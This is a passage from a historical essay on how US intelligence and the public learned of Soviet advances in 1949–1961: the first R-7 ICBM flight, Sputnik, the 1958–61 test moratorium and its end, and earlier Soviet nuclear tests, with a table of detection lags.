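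Wilber Brucker, the US Army Secretary, accepted that the Soviet Union might have flown something but doubted that it had a usable weapon. In the *Press* report *Spectacular Success* (1957), he calls the missile a "research test vehicle" and says it is "a long way from that to an operational vehicle". He was not a neutral judge, since he praised the Army's own Jupiter missile at the same press conference, but he also wanted the intelligence agencies to do all they could to check the claim. *Time* similarly wrote that autumn of a "first test-model" ICBM.

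The people most confident that the test was real were German scientists who had worked on Soviet missiles after the war. They told the newspaper *Die Welt* that there was no doubt about it, according to Papers Past's *German Report On Russia's Missile*. But they described a three-stage craft developed from a captured German plan, with a ramjet (an engine that burns fuel in the air rushing through it) and a warhead with a gliding fin. The missile actually tested, the R-7, had two stages and carried its own oxygen. The scientists were right that the flight had taken place, but they had never had access to the R-7 programme and knew nothing about the missile.

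The same report, printed on 2 September, added that American government sources believed the Soviet Union had fired four and possibly six long-range missiles in the previous two months. The missiles had supposedly travelled 4,000 to 4,500 miles over northern Russia and Siberia. In fact, only two R-7s had taken off in that time, and only one had flown far.

The sources probably mixed up two test ranges. A secret CIA bulletin of 28 August reported six flights of 950 nautical miles from Kapustin Yar between 22 June and 15 August. The new range from Tyuratam was 3,500 nautical miles long, or about 4,030 statute miles. Someone who had heard both figures could easily have combined the number of flights at one range with the length of the other. The phrase "at least four and possibly six" also appears in a later American document, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, where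 it covers the whole period since August 1957. The count was about right by then, since RussianSpaceWeb lists five ICBM test flights from 21 August 1957 to early April 1958.

Soviet newspapers followed up with publicity instead of data. *Claim for Missile* (1957), another *Press* report, gives a calculation by a Soviet general, Pokrovsky, that a warhead moving at 6 kilometres a second and first detected 300 kilometres away would leave 50 seconds' warning. The arithmetic is correct, but it is not evidence that the missile existed.

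### What the CIA could find out

On 23 May 1957 the CIA had told the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security policy, that the Soviets seemed to be preparing to launch an ICBM or a satellite. The text of the briefing, *Latest Soviet Guided Missile Test Activities* (1957), explains why analysts expected flight tests soon. They thought the Soviet ICBM would become a threat in 1960 or 1961, and that testing would have to start at least two or three years earlier. The reasoning was sound, but the first test flight of the missile, the R-7, had already taken place and failed eight days before the briefing.

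The CIA was at first sceptical of the TASS announcement. Its *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1957) for 28 August reported no evidence of a successful launch apart from TASS itself, and less activity at the likely launch sites than analysts would expect for an ICBM. The analysts could not completely discount the claim, because earlier estimates had forecast such a launch fairly soon. They also suggested that the statement might be based on the shorter flights from Kapustin Yar and timed for propaganda.

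Three days later, with new information, the CIA wrote that a launch "may have occurred on 21 August". It gave equal weight to the possibility that the Soviet Union had gained enough confidence from shorter flights to announce an ICBM before it had flown one. This assessment, written by people with access to the secret evidence, was more skeptical than most newspaper coverage.

The U-2 flight of 5 August had photographed the Tyuratam launch site only at an angle. On 28 August another U-2 flew directly over it, and David reports that the pictures showed one finished launch area, a second probably under construction, and rail lines. The interpreters concluded that enough of the site was ready for launches by late August. This removed one possible reason for doubting the announcement, that the Soviet Union had nowhere to launch such a missile from. But the photographs were taken a week after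 the missile's flight, so they could not show that a launch had taken place.

Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, was still cautious when he briefed the National Security Council on 12 September. According to minutes quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he said that the agencies could not be certain that there had been a successful test and had not found some of the activity they expected. He conceded that their coverage of Tyuratam was inadequate and that they might have missed it. Treasury Secretary Anderson suggested publicly offering a large reward to any Soviet missile scientist who defected. Dulles doubted that this was wise, since any such scientist would already know he would be welcome.

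### The estimate of 18 September

The agencies gave their agreed answer in a special estimate of 18 September, the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957). It begins by saying that the Soviet Union "has probably flight-tested" two ICBMs, on 21 August and 7 September. Both dates were right. The second date came from Khrushchev, who told the French politician Édouard Daladier on 9 September that he had watched a successful trial two days earlier. TASS had never dated the first flight, so the analysts must have got 21 August from their own sources, almost certainly from intercepted messages. This date is the best sign that they had independent evidence of the launch.

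The estimate's second conclusion is that the Soviet Union could carry out such tests and that activity on the new range supported its statements. The analysts then admit that their only evidence of the "range, accuracy, or character of the vehicles fired" is the Soviet statements and what they can infer from the length of the range. This inference is weak, because the range's length of 3,500 nautical miles shows only how far its builders meant a missile to fly. A rocket that broke up halfway would have left from the same pad after much the same preparations.

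The Soviet Union had flown at least 275 shorter-range missiles from Kapustin Yar since mid-1953, including seven that flew 950 nautical miles since 22 June, and two probable multi-stage rockets in May. The analysts reasoned that engineers with this experience could start testing an ICBM. They also judged that the new range could have supported limited testing by mid-August. This was correct, but Riabikov and Korolev had already reported the range ready in April.

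The activity that analysts had noticed since late spring showed only that flights "could have occurred", so they relied heavily on their last argument. They wrote that TASS may have timed its announcement for propaganda, but that earlier Soviet claims of this kind had usually rested on "actual performance or assured capability".

How much an announcement should change an analyst's mind depends on how likely the government would have been to make it without a test:

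odds after = odds before × P(announcement if test) / P(announcement if no test)

A self-interested government's statement can still be good evidence if that government seldom bluffs about missile tests. As an invented example, suppose an analyst put the chance that an ICBM had flown at one in three before the announcement, or odds of 1 to 2. If the Soviet government was five times as likely to announce a flight that had happened as one that had not, the announcement would raise the odds to 5 to 2, or about 71 per cent, which would fit the word "probably". Khrushchev's remark to Daladier added less than it seems to, because a government that had bluffed in August would very likely have kept up the story in September.

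The words "or assured capability" weaken the argument. Malenkov had claimed a hydrogen bomb four days before the first Soviet thermonuclear test, so a Soviet claim could come before the event and still prove true. This precedent fitted the sceptical theory of 31 August as well as it fitted a real launch. The estimate presumably rejected that theory because of the intercepts, but the passages about them are still secret.

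The CIA (1959) later advised giving most weight to Soviet officials and scientists who were in a position to know and had been fairly reliable in the past. Khrushchev was certainly in a position to know. He told the truth about this flight, though he called it successful and did not mention the loss of another warhead.

### Reports that the Americans had detected the flight

The 2 September press report implied that Washington had detected long-range flights independently of TASS. Time described an American radar in Turkey as a vital source of information on Soviet missiles, but that radar covered a different test range.

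The September estimate is strong evidence that the August flight was not directly detected. A radar track would have provided some evidence of the missile's range, and the estimate states that no such evidence was available. The estimate was top secret and listed the distances of flights from Kapustin Yar, so there was no reason to conceal a track from its readers. Dulles repeated the admission to the National Security Council on 23 September.

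This does not quite rule out a brief, ambiguous echo that did not show how far the missile flew. But if there was such an echo, it is hard to explain why the CIA could find no evidence except the TASS announcement on 28 August, a week after the flight. David also concludes that the Americans learned of the first flight from TASS and of the second from Khrushchev's remark.

### What the doubters got right

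Brucker was right that the Soviet Union did not yet have a usable weapon. The flight of 7 September went well until the end, when the warhead container disintegrated again. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the container had apparently collided with the rocket's core when the two separated. A warhead first reached the impact area intact on 29 March 1958, seven months after the announcement, and the missile entered service on 20 January 1960, almost two and a half years after it.

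The Presidential Library still says that the dummy warhead of 21 August hit its target "with precision". The Space Review and RussianSpaceWeb both contradict this, and the Soviets would have had little reason to redesign the container later if the first one had worked.

But none of the Western doubters knew about the warhead. Brucker relied on the sound general rule that a missile needs a lot of work between its first test flight and its deployment. He did not need secret information to apply it. Those who suspected in late August that no ICBM had flown also had reasonable grounds, but they were wrong.

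### Why Sputnik was easier to believe

The warhead problem helped lead to the launch of Sputnik. Korolev had proposed launching a satellite soon after the August flight, and the test commission agreed on condition that a second R-7 succeeded. When the second warhead also broke up, the engineers needed weeks or months to find out why. The Space Review explains that a satellite launch would let them keep testing the rest of the rocket in the meantime. Sputnik, launched on 4 October, therefore demonstrated the true part of the August claim, the rocket's power, without having to survive re-entry as a warhead would.

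The designers chose an orbit that would take the satellite over almost all inhabited parts of the world, including the United States. The satellite transmitted a steady beep, and David notes that civilian stations had picked it up by the day after the launch. Listeners did not have to trust TASS or have access to secret intelligence, and they could compare observations with listeners in other countries.

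A listener with a clock could also check that the object was in orbit. The time T that a satellite takes to go round the Earth depends on the average of its greatest and smallest distances from the Earth's centre, a:

T = 2π × √(a³/μ)

Here μ is again the constant for the Earth's gravity. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2016) gives the satellite's height as 215 to 939 kilometres, which makes a about 6,950 kilometres and T about 96 minutes. A listener who timed the orbit to within a minute, allowing for the Earth's rotation between passes, could calculate the average height to within about 50 kilometres. The Doppler effect provided a second check. At 20 megahertz, close to one of Sputnik's frequencies, the signal's frequency drops by a total of nearly 1,000 hertz during a pass overhead. An aircraft or a transmitter on the ground could not have produced such a drop.

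Sputnik did not immediately convince everyone that the Soviet Union had flown an ICBM. At Eisenhower's news conference on 9 October, a reporter said that Russia "has launched" a satellite but used the word "claim" for the ICBM flight (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). According to Time, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer of West Germany argued that Sputnik's height of 560 miles was only the distance from Bonn to Vienna and did not prove that the Soviet Union could fire anything thousands of miles.

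Adenauer was looking at the wrong measurement, because speed matters much more than height. Ignoring the air and the height at which the engines stop, the lowest speed that will carry a missile to its target is

v = √((μ/R) × 2k/(1 + k)), with k = sin(φ/2)

R is the Earth's radius and φ is the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the Earth's centre. The formula gives about 6.4 kilometres a second for the flight to Kamchatka and 7.2 for a flight of 10,000 kilometres. Sputnik was moving at almost 8 kilometres a second at its lowest point. A rocket that could put Sputnik in orbit could therefore send an object of the same weight to the United States.

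Sputnik's weight was its main weakness as evidence of a Soviet missile, because the satellite was far lighter than the R-7's planned warhead of more than five tonnes. Fred Whipple, the director of the Smithsonian Observatory, was therefore careful to say in The Christian Science Monitor's *Made-in-U.S.S.R. 'Moon' Circles Earth; Space Era Advent Jolts Washington* that the satellite indicated Russian "potential" in missiles. Radio listeners could not measure its weight. Moscow gave it as about 185 pounds (84 kilograms), and the Department of Defense's *Spacecraft Passenger* reports that many people in the West thought someone had misplaced the decimal point.

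American officials were less surprised than the public. Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's journal, note that the agencies had estimated in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite before the end of the year. They distinguish this warning from knowledge of the launch date, which Washington did not have. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, remembered that the President worried less about the satellite than about what it revealed about the Soviet ability to attack with long-range missiles.

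On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which carried a dog and weighed about 1,100 pounds. According to David, American analysts calculated that the same propulsion could deliver a 2,000-pound warhead over 5,500 nautical miles, enough to reach the United States. They still had to rely on Moscow Radio for the satellite's weight.

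## The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear bomb in almost three years, and the White House announced the explosion the same day. Washington's only known warning was advance word of the Soviet government's announcement, on the evening of 30 August, that it would resume testing. By 1961 the Americans could detect a large explosion in the air within hours, but they were hardly better at predicting one than they had been in 1949.

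### A halt without inspectors

The moratorium was never a treaty. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to hold a conference of scientists on how to monitor a ban, which met in Geneva that summer. On 22 August, the day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through more tests in the autumn, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November.

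A later American estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, calls the pledges not to test "unilateral undertakings". The term is accurate because each government could withdraw its promise and none had accepted inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first.

The Geneva experts had designed a monitoring system, but nobody built it. It would have had 170 control posts to collect debris and record pressure waves, ground shock and radio pulses. The experts thought it could detect explosions in the air down to 1 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide whether a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection.

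The hard part was telling a small underground test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be upwards. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is upwards at some seismographs and downwards at others. If the event is small, background noise hides the first movement, and the two can't be told apart this way.

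In the autumn of 1958 the United States exploded several bombs underground in a series called Hardtack II. AFOAT-1's first analysis of the recordings concluded that explosions would be much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought, and that more earthquakes matched a given small yield. The yearly number of earthquakes N of at least magnitude m roughly follows

log₁₀ N = A − b × m

where b is close to 1 and A depends on how active the region is. If an explosion's signal is 0.3 of a magnitude weaker than expected, about twice as many earthquakes are large enough to be confused with it. An estimate of A that is 0.3 too high has the same effect on the count. AFOAT-1 had made an error of the latter kind. Burr and Montford report that its figures for small Soviet earthquakes were "too high by a significant factor". The Soviet side rightly challenged them, and even some Air Force scientists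 had doubts, but the work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come out.

Eisenhower's science advisers published the main points of the analysis in January 1959. The Soviet negotiators called it a "diversion" and refused to discuss any technical basis except the experts' report. Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country that cheated could also muffle an underground explosion, perhaps to a tenth of its normal shock, so that a 5-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed with Teller.

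American negotiators wanted visits to settle the doubtful cases. In the early 1960s their usual figure was 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, while the Soviet side usually offered three. If inspectors choose a share q of the events at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one, the chance of catching at least one of n hidden tests is

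P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 visits to about 100 events, a single test has a 20 per cent chance of discovery and a series of ten has an 89 per cent chance. With three visits, the chance for ten tests drops to 26 per cent. The number of visits therefore made a substantial difference, at least for a country that wanted to test repeatedly. Khrushchev had another reason to keep the number low. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

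These arguments all concerned hidden tests. Inspectors investigating an unexplained tremor would not have learned that a government was about to resume testing openly.

### What Washington expected

American studies in 1961 focused on the same concern. In March a panel under James Fisk sent the government a technical report for the Geneva talks. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2* lists Doyle Northrup, from the Air Force's detection programme, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky among the panel's members. On 25 April the intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on whether the Soviet Union might be testing during the moratorium.

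Kennedy then asked for another panel, under Panofsky. The Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* lists its subjects as America's ability to detect tests and the quality of each side's warheads, with a supplement on the intelligence about Soviet testing during the moratorium. The panel decided that the intelligence did not show whether the Soviet Union had tested in that period. A footnote to a letter by Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, records that Allen Dulles agreed with the panel on 3 August and had no important new information.

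Panofsky presented his findings to the National Security Council on 8 August. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* records his view that a country could always hide its tests if it tried hard enough, and that a longer American pause would do no critical harm in the short run. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more worried about what the Soviet Union might have done since 1958 and complained of poor intelligence on its weapons. Dulles replied that the agencies knew much more than Lemnitzer supposed. On 15 August Kennedy asked for a report on this dispute and gave the two sides two weeks, until the day before the Soviet announcement, to state any basic disagreement.

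The Council also heard strong hints from Khrushchev. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, reported that Khrushchev had spoken of pressure from his military and of 100-megaton bombs as an economical way to use his large rockets. A bomb of that size would have needed a test. But Khrushchev often boasted about weapons, and he had not said that he would test, let alone when.

Most of the discussion was about when the United States should resume testing. Brown wrote in his letter that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted underground tests as soon as politically expedient. Kennedy told the Council that the country should clearly resume "fairly soon". He planned to send Ambassador Arthur Dean back to Geneva first for "one last try", according to *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1961).

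McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, reported in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* (Bundy, 1961) that Eisenhower's former science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought the Russians were "champing at the bit" in the hope that the Americans would test first. Kistiakowsky was right that they wanted to test, but anyone who accepted his view had reason to think that Washington controlled the timing.

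### The decision in Moscow

Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told a meeting of weapon scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev rejected his advice.

The American agencies gave a different date in a special estimate of 7 September, the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought the Soviet leaders had decided to resume testing "probably in late July", after many months of preparing the test sites in case they were needed. They listed several technical motives, such as developing lighter warheads and very large ones, and considered work on missile defence the most urgent, but said they did not yet know enough about the new tests to determine their purpose.

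The agencies believed the political motive for the tests was the dispute over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights of access to West Berlin, and Western governments had responded with military preparations. According to the estimate, he first displayed new aircraft, halted troop reductions and increased the defence budget, then turned to nuclear tests when these measures failed to change Western policy.

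This explanation fits poorly with Sakharov's date of 10 July. Khrushchev had announced the budget increase and the halt to troop reductions on 8 July, and the air display was on 9 July, so he could not yet have known whether these measures had worked. Berlin may still have mattered, because the crisis had been growing since early June, and a formal decision may have followed the meeting with the scientists. But the tests look more like part of the same campaign than a last resort after it had failed.

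The agencies' account of the months before is more convincing. They noticed that Soviet negotiators had lost interest in a treaty in early spring, and thought Moscow was then waiting for the Americans to test first and take the blame. By July or August the Americans had still not tested. If this is right, each government spent part of 1961 hoping the other would end the moratorium.

A conference of non-aligned countries was about to open in Belgrade, and the agencies thought Moscow preferred to make the announcement before the delegates condemned any return to testing. New Western proposals at Geneva may have been another reason to hurry. These inferences are plausible, but the estimate cites no Soviet source for them.

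### Why the preparations were hard to read

Analysts could follow a new missile range through its unusual flights, building work and staff. Preparations for a nuclear test were harder to identify because the Soviet Union already had two test sites, at Semipalatinsk and on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, with roads, instruments and permanent crews. More activity at either site could have meant maintenance, research or an exercise.

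The radiation from an unexploded bomb is also far too weak to detect from another country. Photographs might have shown new towers or instrument bunkers, but U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and the first photographic satellites took much coarser pictures than the U-2 had. Bombs dropped from aircraft also need less construction at the test site than bombs on towers or in tunnels.

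Even good evidence of preparations would not have shown whether the Soviet Union had decided to test. On 8 August Bundy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan for American tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Documents*. A Soviet agent who obtained that request would have learned that the United States wanted to be able to test, but not whether Kennedy would order it. American analysts had the same difficulty with the Soviet sites, because a contingency plan and a firm decision would have produced much the same activity until very late.

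### What warning reached Kennedy

TASS broadcast the announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, which was 2 a.m. on 31 August in Moscow. The Office of the Historian says that the American government knew beforehand "through intelligence channels" that the announcement was coming and had begun drafting a reply, which the White House released at about 9 p.m.

Kennedy's staff probably learned of the Soviet decision only hours before the broadcast. If they had known for several days, they probably would not have needed two hours after it to finish a short statement. *The President's Intelligence Checklist 25 August 1961* (1961), the CIA's daily summary for Kennedy, mentions Berlin, Brazil and Korea but no preparations for tests. This is weaker evidence, because censors removed several passages from the released version. Dean also made new proposals at Geneva that week. The administration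 might have done this for appearances even if it expected the talks to collapse, but in July it had planned his return for its own reasons.

An entry in the CIA's online catalogue appears to contradict this. It dates the agency's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) to 4 August 1961, almost four weeks before the announcement. If the date were right, the agencies would have been analysing the Soviet resumption before it happened.

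The August date is almost certainly a cataloguing error. A second CIA entry with the same title gives the date as 7 September. The CIA's scanned copy of the September estimate has a cover, a distribution notice and three pages of text, which matches the five pages listed for the supposed August paper. Dulles wrote on 3 August that he had nothing important to add on Soviet testing, and five days later the National Security Council was still discussing a Soviet return to testing as a possibility. The September estimate cites the April paper as the last one on secret testing and does not mention an August paper.

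The announcement came about a day before the first explosion, which left too little time for diplomacy to prevent the test. Stalin had given no notice of the first Soviet test in 1949.

### From explosion to announcement

The first bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk on 1 September. By the middle of the month the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range.

The test of 16 September shows how routine detection had become. NZPA-Reuter's *Two Explosions As U.S. Resumes Testing* reports that the Atomic Energy Commission announced that afternoon an explosion near Novaya Zemlya "of the order of a megaton". The Central Meteorological Office in Tokyo announced it the same day, after Japanese stations recorded unusual air pressure. Novaya Zemlya is about 6,000 kilometres from Tokyo, so the pressure wave would have taken about five and a half hours to arrive. The office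 could locate the explosion only as a considerable distance to the north-west, and it estimated the yield at several megatons. Still, a civilian weather service in a third country had confirmed the finding of a secret American detection system.

An American tally gives 45 Soviet tests in the 65 days from 1 September, while Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 59 for all of 1961. The secret American count may have been higher than the published one, since Time's *The Grimmest Meeting*, an account of a later briefing for Kennedy, refers to more than 50. The remaining difference is probably mostly small explosions, which were easier to miss.

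Finding out what the bombs were took much longer. *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16* (Bethe, Foster and colleagues, 1962) records three meetings between November and January to study data from AFTAC, AFOAT-1's successor.

The largest test was also the easiest to foresee. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over Novaya Zemlya, more than 2,000 times the yield of Joe-1. Khrushchev had mentioned 100-megaton bombs to McCloy in the summer, and on 17 October he publicly announced a 50-megaton test for the end of the month. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, Cabell, the CIA's acting director, told Kennedy that the Soviets might test a bomb of considerably higher yield than any before, to strengthen their military image. The estimate the next day made a similar forecast. Both forecasts were correct, but they mainly show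 how easy it is to get warning of a test when the government planning it wants to frighten people.

### Kennedy's reply

In its statement of 30 August, the White House (1961) recalled Dean from Geneva and accused the Soviet government of abandoning serious negotiations so that it could test. The next day, in *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*, Kennedy (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" but described the American stockpile as wholly adequate. This assessment did not suggest an urgent military need for tests.

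Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what to do next. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to use the outrage. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)* (1961), he proposed taking the matter to the Security Council and then to the General Assembly, with a vote by mid-October, before Kennedy made a final decision. He telephoned Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, to say that the Soviet announcement was "not a blow; it is a bonanza". McCloy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy)*, agreed that the announcement was a propaganda gift but opposed an appeal to the United Nations. He assumed that the United States would resume testing and that the only open question was when.

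On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev an immediate agreement to stop tests in the atmosphere. They asked for no inspectors, because they considered existing means of detection adequate for such tests. Methods developed since 1949 made the offer possible, and it avoided the quarrel over earthquakes. It also suited the United States, which was readier to test underground than in the atmosphere. Khrushchev rejected it on 9 September.

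On 5 September, before he had an answer to his offer, Kennedy ordered tests underground and in the laboratory (Kennedy 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), though he left the offer open for another four days. The first American test, of low yield, took place in Nevada at 1 p.m. on 15 September. At the meeting of 8 August, Kennedy had asked what would happen if the United States tested underground while the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere, as they were both doing by mid-September, but nobody had given him a decisive answer.

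Kennedy's press secretary said that the United States would not announce its tests in advance or announce all of them afterwards. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already considered how to keep the tests secret. In *Memorandum from Seaborg to the File, August 23*, he suggests answering questions with "no comment" and getting the cooperation of nearby universities that had seismographs, possibly by giving them research contracts.

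### Who had used the moratorium to prepare?

When the White House announced the first American test, it said that the Soviet Union had resumed testing without warning but "after a great deal of preparation". A stronger claim is that the Soviet Union used the moratorium to prepare while the United States did nothing.

The Soviet Union almost certainly began preparing for the tests before July. Even the lower count of 45 shots in 65 days is about two every three days, and no laboratory could have designed and built that many devices between July and September. Bethe and colleagues also found the Soviet development tests highly sophisticated. The preparations did not break any promise, because the moratorium covered explosions, not design or construction. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960, so it gives no sign of the secret testing that American panels had worried about.

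The date when preparations began is less certain. The September estimate refers to "many months" of preparations at the test sites, which could mean since early 1961 or somewhat longer. It does not show that Moscow entered the moratorium in 1958 intending to break it. In a 1958 report published by the Office of the Historian, a working group had pointed out that the effect of a halt on weapon laboratories would depend partly on whether their staff thought it permanent. Staff in either country who expected to test again would keep developing ideas.

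American laboratories kept working. They were already allowed experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to up to ten pounds of TNT, and on 8 August Kennedy raised the limit to one ton, about 200 times as much. They carried out an underground test only ten days after he ordered one, so they must have done some preparation beforehand.

The Americans were much less ready for a large series. In July and August officials had listed the cable they would need, but apparently nobody ordered it until September. On 29 September the Joint Chiefs recommended atmospheric tests, and on 2 November Kennedy announced preparations for them. The series began only in the spring of 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. Some of the delay was political, because Kennedy had not yet decided whether he wanted such tests, and he needed British agreement to use Christmas Island in the Pacific.

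The Soviet Union prepared more than the United States, especially for testing in the air, but the United States had also made preparations. Preparing in secret was harder for the Americans. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Seaborg warns that further preparations would become known and would be "tantamount to resuming testing". An American president who wanted the moratorium to last therefore had to accept that the country would be less ready to test if it ended.

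## How long each side took to learn of the other's advances

The U.S. government took 25 days to announce the first Soviet atomic explosion in 1949, but announced the first Soviet test of 1961 on the day it took place.

The table gives each lag in brackets, in calendar days from the event. The first signal is the earliest evidence that American officials recognised at the time, which excludes the faint sound recordings of Joe-1 that analysts found later. The report to the president is the first dated message giving him the news. An agreed judgement is one made by several agencies together or by a panel of scientists. The public statement is the first by either government. A cell is empty where no document establishes the date. Time zones can shift any figure by a day.

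| Soviet event | First signal | Report to the president | Agreed judgement | Public statement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb, 29 Aug 1949 | 3 Sept (5) | 9 Sept (11) | 20 Sept (22) | 23 Sept (25) | fallout |
| Second test, 24 Sept 1951 | | | | 3 Oct (9) | sound, fallout |
| Third test, 19 Oct 1951 | | | | 22 Oct (3) | probably sound, later fallout |
| Layered hydrogen bomb, 12 Aug 1953 | 12 Aug (0) | | 11 Sept (30) | 20 Aug (8) | pressure or ground waves, fallout |
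| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, 22 Nov 1955 | 22 Nov (0) | 22 Nov (0) | | 23 Nov (1) | pressure or ground waves, fallout |
| Missile with a live nuclear warhead, 2 Feb 1956 | February, day unknown | | | | possibly fallout |
| First ICBM flight, 21 Aug 1957 | 26 Aug (5) | 28 Aug (7) | 18 Sept (28) | 26 Aug (5) | Soviet statement, intercepts |
| Second ICBM flight, 7 Sept 1957 | 9 Sept (2) | | 18 Sept (11) | | Khrushchev's remark, intercepts |
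| Sputnik, 4 Oct 1957 | 4 Oct (0) | | | 4 Oct (0) | Soviet statement, radio signals |
| Return to testing, 1 Sept 1961 | 1 Sept (0) | | 7 Sept (6) | 1 Sept (0) | probably pressure or ground waves |

The presidents knew of some of these events earlier than the table shows, since the White House announced the tests of 1951 and 1961. The entry for 28 August 1957 refers to the CIA's daily bulletin, which David describes as the president's intelligence digest.

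### The tests of 1951 and 1956

American stations picked up a sound wave from the second Soviet test. Sands, Norris and Cochran report in *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* that the wave was about as strong as those from the American tests at Eniwetok that spring, measured at comparable distances. Truman's press secretary announced "another atomic bomb" on 3 October (statement reprinted by the Office of the Historian). Stalin confirmed the test in *Pravda* three days later.

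Sands and colleagues write that a leak led officials to announce the third test "prematurely", before a full evaluation. In 1949 the debris had taken five days to reach the first aircraft, so the White House, making its announcement after three days, may have had little more than a sound wave as evidence. According to the *Press* report *Third Explosion in Russia* (1951), the secretary now said "atomic explosion" instead of "bomb" and refused to explain the change or give the date. Chemists later concluded that this device had probably exploded well above the ground, while the second had gone off on or just under the surface. The change in wording therefore did not indicate which of the two was closer to a usable weapon.

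Estimating the yield took longer and involved a good deal of assumption. Debris can show what share of the bomb's fuel split, but not how much fuel there was. Splitting a kilogram of plutonium or uranium-235 releases about 17.5 kilotons, so the yield W is

W = 17.5 × (m₁e₁ + m₂e₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the kilograms of plutonium and uranium, and e₁ and e₂ the shares of each that split. For the third bomb, the analysts put e₁ at 0.35 from the debris. They assumed 0.23 for the uranium and a core of 3.5 kilograms of plutonium and 7 of uranium. That gives 49.6 kilotons, and an American estimate of January 1953 gave about 50. Three of the four inputs were assumptions, so the close match shows only how the analysts got their figure.

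The table has the least information on the test of February 1956, although it was the first time the Soviet Union fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Norris and Cochran identify the missile as an R-5M launched from Kapustin Yar. Its 0.3-kiloton warhead exploded near the surface about 150 kilometres east of Aralsk, in Kazakhstan. The list by Sands and colleagues, which draws on declassified American intelligence papers, has no explosion on that day. It mentions only short-lived radioactivity in February, which suggested further Soviet tests, possibly in north-eastern Siberia. If this was debris from the missile's warhead, the suggested location was wrong by thousands of kilometres.

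The Diyarbakir radar may also have tracked the R-5M, since it recorded flights of that length from Kapustin Yar in 1956. But a live warhead gives the same radar echo as a dummy, so an analyst would have had to connect a trace of fallout with one ordinary-looking flight among at least 22 that year. There is no sign that anyone did. The missile entered service in late 1956, and Western officials first saw it at the Moscow parade of 7 November 1957, 21 months after the test.

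The public record of the test is still unclear. NTI's *Aralsk* cites different sources for the explosion and the missile test, and another for an underwater nuclear explosion there in February 1955. The underwater claim is probably wrong, because Norris and Cochran place all three Soviet underwater tests at Novaya Zemlya.

### Two delays of about four weeks

The United States collected the first radioactive filter on 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet nuclear explosion of 29 August. Hillenkoetter sent Truman a memorandum on 9 September, after 11 days, and Truman made his public statement on 23 September, after 25. The first Soviet ICBM flight was on 21 August 1957. TASS announced it on 26 August, five days later, and US intelligence agencies agreed on their estimate on 18 September, after 28 days.

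The 25-day and 28-day figures measure different things, because the first ends with a public statement and the second with a secret estimate. The Bush panel's report, on day 22, is the closest match to the 1957 estimate, but its finding was much firmer than the estimate's "probably."

In 1949 collecting and analysing debris took most of the time. By one account, 95 per cent of the experts analysing the data were convinced by 14 September, day 16. The rest of the delay was partly Truman's choice. George Elsey, a White House aide, took notes on Truman's account, which survive with a draft of the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). According to the notes, advisers had told Truman about ten days earlier that the scientists were sure, and the military wanted to release the news at once. Truman held it back because he wanted to be certain, and because Britain was about to devalue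 the pound and he thought two shocks would be too much.

Britain announced the devaluation on 18 September, and the Bush panel did not report until the 20th, so concern about the pound probably caused a delay of a few days at most. The notes are also rough, and in a crossed-out passage an adviser reports plutonium off Kamchatka on 28 August, the day before the explosion.

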